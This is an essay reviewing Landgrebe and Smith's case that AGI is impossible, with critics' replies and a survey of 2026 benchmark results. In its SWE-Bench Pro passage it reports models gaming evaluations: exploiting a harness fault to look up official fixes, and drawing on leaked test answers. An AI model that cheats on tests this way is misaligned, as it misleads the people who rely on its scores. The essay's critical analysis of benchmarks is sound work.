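Another objection, which the second edition of the book addresses, is that a computer could do whatever a physical brain does. A principle from physics makes this objection precise. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, by which he meant a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It is stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a mechanical procedure.

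Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that it would not help even if it were true. To simulate a brain, an engineer would need its Hamiltonian (the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes), the exact starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can obtain any of these. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

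The point about measurement is a good objection to building a mind by copying a brain particle by particle. The point about prediction is weaker, because a human brain cannot predict an open environment either. If an exact simulation of a person received the same kind of sensory input as the person, it would cope with the world about as well as the person does, and would therefore be an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

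Neither point applies to a system that learns behaviour from examples. The developers of a language model do not need the Hamiltonian of a brain, just as a balloonist does not need to track the atoms in the balloon. Rapaport takes the balloon example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who observes that most of the information in the atomic description would only distract the pilot. To argue against learning systems, Landgrebe and Smith have to rely on the claim that nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

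Their reply also softens the universal claim that the same paper makes. They now claim only that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state of a complex system, an obstacle they call "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". They say they do not claim that the system's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew both.

### Rapaport and the two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport had identified this tension in his paper for the 2024 symposium. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (nobody currently knows a method for modelling complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (no such method could exist), and on that basis objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot and cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every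 program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only a survey of methods that have failed and appeals to the authority of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg.

Rapaport's other objection is that an imperfect model may be enough. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine need only fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith wanted self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers lack. Rapaport would instead count serious accidents, and would accept a car that had new kinds of accident if the total were lower. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

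They answered in 2024 that perfection plays no part in their argument, and noted that Rapaport had used some form of the word 33 times. They said that mathematics cannot model any complex system well enough, including a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. Nobody understands how the parrot does this, so nobody knows how to emulate it at any level of exactness. They also suggested that the limits of mathematics probably have a biological basis in the human mind.

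This answers the charge that they demand perfection, but it does not address the distinction between the two meanings of "cannot". Nobody understands the parrot, but this is a fact about present knowledge, and so an instance of the Epistemic Cannot. The suggestion about biology would support the stronger claim if there were evidence for it, but they gave none. Engineers also do not always need to understand something before they can build it. Developers train networks to do things that they cannot explain in detail, and they found the parameters of today's language models by optimisation, without first developing a theory of language.

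### Simon on coping and copying

Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems are impossible to model adequately, and he thinks the limits are matters of principle. To examine what follows for intelligence, he presents Landgrebe and Smith with a dilemma about the word "cope" in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* The word might mean doing as well as someone who had accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people. In that case, he argues, humans don't cope, because they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, lose money on shares and sometimes elect con men. Or it might mean muddling through with rules of thumb, as people do. But many rules of thumb are easy to compute, and nobody has shown that a computer couldn't muddle through as well.

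Landgrebe and Smith's reply on this point was unusually short: "Very well. We agree." They said that Simon had constructed the argument he attacked, and that he was welcome to repair it by giving up the idea that the brain is a computer. They have some grounds for this, because in Simon's version the conclusion is that brains are not computers, while their argument is about what engineers can build. But their definition of AGI includes a machine that copes about as well as people do. If people cope without adequate models, Landgrebe and Smith must explain why a machine would need them. It isn't enough to say that machines can run only mathematical models, because a partial model might let a machine cope that well.

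Simon's other argument distinguishes copying one individual from producing another of the same type. His review of the book used hurricanes to make the point, and his symposium paper uses drum machines. The SP-1200, a sampler popular in hip-hop, placed beats on a coarse grid and could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. It still made music, and anyone who denied this would have to show that the missing nuance is what makes something music. Simon argues that a machine could likewise have human-level intelligence without behaving the way human beings in general do. He does not claim to have shown that such a machine is possible.

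In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith address Simon's remark that simple programs can generate complex behaviour, but not the drum machine. An example of such a program is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that output resembling that of a complex system does not make the program a complex system, and give ChatGPT as an example. This does not refute Simon's argument, which is about what a machine can do and does not require the program to be a complex system.

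The distinction matters for language models because they write without copying any particular writer. Predicting exactly what Barry Smith will say at a dinner might require a model of Smith and everyone else at the table, but saying something sensible there requires much less. Much of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns forecasting, and it would be more persuasive if they showed that acting sensibly requires forecasts of that kind. They could still argue that producing a new member of a type requires an adequate model of the type, and that nobody has one for human intelligence.

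### What counts as a machine

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, agree with Landgrebe and Smith about digital computers but think that the word "never" goes too far. They imagine a distant civilisation that manufactures self-copying microbes, some of which drift to Earth and evolve into human beings. They define a machine to include anything that evolved from an artefact and has working parts and a purpose, so the humans in this story would be machines, and machines would already rule the world. They consider the story highly improbable, but their argument only requires it to be possible. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a machine is a logic system that people plan and build to behave in an intended way, so it cannot evolve. They also objected that one clause of the argument Schulz and Hastings attributed to them appears nowhere in the book, overlooking that Schulz and Hastings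 had labelled the summary "our formulation". Landgrebe and Smith's definition protects their thesis by narrowing it. If engineers ever made something that evolved intelligence, they could say that it was no longer a machine.

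## Whether the progress of language models counts against the claim

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous finalist in a book review contest, cites the progress of language models against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible. It notes that the pair treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. The reviewer answered them with the words attributed to Galileo, "and yet it moves", and judged that language models had mastered syntax and were making headway with meaning.

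Progress alone doesn't settle the question, because Landgrebe and Smith expect models to keep improving at the regular part of language. The reviewer was also unsure how far the improvement would go, and described the ARC tasks as still far off. These are puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. By September 2026 the tasks were no longer far off, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98.5 per cent on the original set.

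In the comments on the review, one Astral Codex Ten reader thought it silly to argue from the faults of current products when GPT-4 was so far ahead of GPT-2. Another asked whether the argument proves too much, since anything mathematically impossible for a computer would be impossible for a person too. A third replied that someone can believe people are wholly material without believing that a computer can calculate everything matter does. Landgrebe and Smith hold roughly this view, so they don't contradict themselves in the way the objection suggests. Noah Carl and Emil Kirkegaard also debated the thesis with them on Aporia's podcast *Debate*, which covers the limits of machine learning, novelty in AI and the evolution of intelligence.

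### The benchmark evidence

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that the evidence of progress comes from unreliable benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, and submits a change. The change succeeds if it passes tests that the model cannot see.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Landgrebe and Smith give both figures correctly. But most of the flaws make models look worse than they are, because a model could fix the bug and still fail. In 35.5 per cent of the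 reviewed problems, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the description did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description left out. The flawed problems they found number about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

Contamination, by contrast, can raise a model's score. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording for some problems, so each had been trained on at least part of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which was not specified in the description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

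Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro* to reduce contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at release, against over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith mistakenly say that the 23 per cent was scored on code that is not publicly available. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* shows that it came from 731 public tasks, taken from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. On private code from start-ups, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8 per cent and GPT-5 14.9 per cent, lower figures that would have helped their case. They acknowledge that the new tasks were longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap.

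A bigger problem is that these scores were about a year old when the paper appeared. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation to use it. A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks must be passing some of the broken ones, perhaps because the checks are too lenient or because the model has seen the answers.

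Scale Labs runs the models itself, under more uniform conditions, and its best public score is 61.5 per cent. On the private code, which is not on the internet, the best score is 51.5 per cent, according to Morph, a company that sells coding tools. That is almost three times the best score at release. Some of the gain may come from cheating. Morph reports that a fault in the software that connects models to the test let them look up the official fix in a project's history. In a check of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did this 21 per cent of the time. The top private scores came from runs with the same software, and Scale has not published whether those runs used the repaired version.

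Programmers can avoid leaked answers by writing new tasks. DeepSWE does this with problems that real projects could have but nobody has solved in public. GPT-5.5 solved 70 per cent of them, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Landgrebe and Smith's low early scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do with unfamiliar code in 2026.

Their evidence about other kinds of test is stronger. They cite a 2024 study by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to do without having seen the question. They also discuss Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith credit this finding to "Singh et al.", but their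 reference list gives an unrelated paper by a different Singh. The passage they quote comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues. Their reference for MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, also leads to the wrong paper, one on automated planning.

Landgrebe and Smith explain all these faults in the benchmarks by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. The law gives a reason to distrust a rising score, but it doesn't show that the ability behind the score has stayed the same. Landgrebe and Smith largely accept this. They concede that flawed benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis, and that models keep making "measurable, if more modest" progress on tests that resist contamination. They also write that AI-written code has very high error rates, though in a footnote they call language models "very effective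 and efficient" in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

### Problems that are not in the training data

Landgrebe and Smith predict that constantly renewed tests will expose a weakness in the models, which they say cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it, since chatbots answer sentences every day that nobody has written before. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean problems of a new kind. They say the weakness is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple.

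Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could steadily increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions and failed completely on large ones. In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that a solution for 15 disks takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the models could write one. He also noticed that some versions of another of the puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution.

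The limit on length doesn't explain every failure, because the models also failed at ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's claim. Many programming textbooks give the method for solving it, so it was certainly in the models' training data. The models failed to carry out a familiar method reliably over many steps, which is a real weakness but not the one Landgrebe and Smith describe.

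ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test. It is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the goal and how the game works by exploring (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The organisers keep some games hidden so that "these games can't be memorized" (ARC Prize, 2026). When the test came out in spring 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World.

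In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand as it discovered them, and used them to plan. The run cost nearly $19,000. Landgrebe and Smith's paper is dated a few weeks later and doesn't mention the result.

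They could answer that the games have fixed rules and are therefore logic systems, which they never said were beyond machines. This would protect the claim about complex systems but not the prediction about missing training material, because the hidden games were not in the training material. According to The Decoder, Chollet thought at the launch that people could hold only two positions: either AGI is possible and will eventually solve the games, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. The result counts against the second position, although solving these games is far from doing everything a person can.

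Computer security provides something close to the renewed test that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. OpenAI worried that the models had read about the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0 per cent and Sol's to 5.5 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith would expect a fall of this size, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. But if models cannot cope with new material at all, they would not expect Astra to do so much better than Sol on the second version.

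Research mathematics tests a different kind of novelty, because the proof of an open problem cannot be in a model's training data. For more than a decade, the best result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Larger results followed in November 2026, including an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI also released an AI-produced algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades.

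People posed the problems and developed the earlier methods that the new proofs build on, and OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186. Landgrebe and Smith could add that mathematics is about as far from a complex system as a subject can be. But if the new proofs only recombine known material, then recombination can solve problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, and the fact that a model only recombines is no longer much evidence of what it can't do.

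In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and found clearer limits. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Judging what matters in a messy set of results is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith mean by intelligence than proving a theorem is, and their scepticism has more support here.

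### Practical knowledge

In his 2024 essay, Smith gives a reason why such judgement should be hard for machines. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. People who can ride a bicycle usually can't state the rules they follow, and reading the rules would not enable anyone else to ride. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit and argued that science depends on it. At first, a student radiologist can't see what an expert is describing in an X-ray. The student learns to see it by looking at many X-rays while listening to the expert, and neither could write the skill down in full.

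Smith concludes that AI models built on a "purely rational and discursive conception of human knowledge" cannot come close to such skills. This is a good objection to the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, when programmers tried to write down experts' knowledge as rules. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples and whose makers can't state the resulting rules either. In a footnote, Smith gives speaking a language as a case of knowing how, because English speakers pronounce the "th" in "this" and "thing" differently without being aware of it. This example creates a difficulty for his argument, because he also counts language among the things that narrow AI can already do.

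The 2026 paper has a better version of the argument, that nobody could ever collect training data for practical intelligence. Much of what a carer or a carpenter does leaves no record, but driving can be recorded very well with video and sensors, so the argument has to be made separately for each skill.

Smith takes some of his examples from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2024 offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. Marcus's list includes driving reliably in an unfamiliar place and looking after children in an unfamiliar home. Smith adds reading medical scans to diagnose and treat patients, settling disputes, running a company and doing anything creative. He writes that narrow AI has failed to achieve "any sort of success" in these areas, and he believes it always will. In late 2025 he added poker, saying in an interview transcribed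 in Kinsella's *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* that it would be impossible to build a machine that beats people at the game when the players can see each other.

| Task | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in new places | Partly done | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but in areas their operators have prepared |
| Reading medical scans | Partly done | Programs detect some diseases well, but doctors remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment |
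| Scientific discovery | Done in mathematics, partly done elsewhere | AI has helped prove major open conjectures, but does worse at open-ended research |
| Creative work | Partly done | Models write verse and fiction that many readers like, but critics dispute its quality |
| Poker face to face | Not done | No well-known match has tested it |

Smith's phrase "any sort of success" was already too strong when he wrote it. In a Swedish breast cancer trial published in 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly divided about 80,000 women into two halves and used AI to help screen one half. Screening with AI found at least as many cancers as the usual method, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. In the month of Smith's essay, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers could not tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets and on average preferred ChatGPT's.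 The readers were not experts, and their preferences don't settle which poems are better, but this is still some success. A weaker claim, that machines don't yet do most of these jobs as fully and independently as people, fits the evidence much better.

The poker prediction is easier to prove wrong than Smith seems to think. In a two-player game, there is a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and programs that approximated it beat leading professionals in 2017. Such a program doesn't need to read its opponent's face, and if it played at a table, using a camera to see the cards, its opponent would have no face to read. With more players, the people could at least read each other, so the program's advantage would be less certain. Smith may have meant that no machine will learn to read people as a good player does, which is a more interesting prediction, but winning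 at poker would not test it.

### What would count as a refutation

Smith made the poker prediction after the interviewer, Adam Haman, asked whether he and Landgrebe were 100 per cent certain of their claims. He answered that this doesn't matter, and that "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery". He said it would be boring to add that they might be wrong. Kinsella records that Haman laughed, and the remark was obviously partly a joke. It also has some merit, because a bold claim is easier to test than a cautious one, but only if the people making it say what would make them give it up.

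Landgrebe and Smith make it difficult for the progress of language models to count against their claim. Near the end of their paper, they say they are confident that no one can design a test that detects reliable performance in changing conditions without becoming a target for developers. A few paragraphs later, they predict that tests "resistant to optimization" will show that machines will not become intelligent. But such tests can't show anything if they can't exist. And if every test becomes a target, Landgrebe and Smith can dismiss any good result as the product of optimisation while still accepting bad results as evidence.

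Their explanation of good benchmark scores has a similar problem. They write D₀ ∩ D₁ ≠ ∅, meaning that the cases in training and the cases in use overlap, and say that performance depends on the size of the overlap. The audits found that in some cases it does. But all learning involves some overlap, such as that between a medical student's textbooks and her patients. To show that a model has merely memorised its answers, they need evidence of leaked questions or of scores that collapse on new ones. Unless they limit what counts as overlap, they could use it to explain away any success.

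Their definition of AGI includes a machine that copes with the world's problems about as well as people do, which suggests a fairer test. The two sides could agree in advance on a varied list of jobs, including some that involve children, patients and quarrelling colleagues, and on how well ordinary people do them. A machine would then have to do these jobs for months, in places its developers had not seen, with no more help than a new employee gets. Nothing described above comes close to passing such a test. Marcus's bet had most of the features a fair test needs, because he named the tasks and set a date. Smith kept the tasks but replaced the date with "forever", so a single machine that passed would refute his version, but no number of failures could confirm it.
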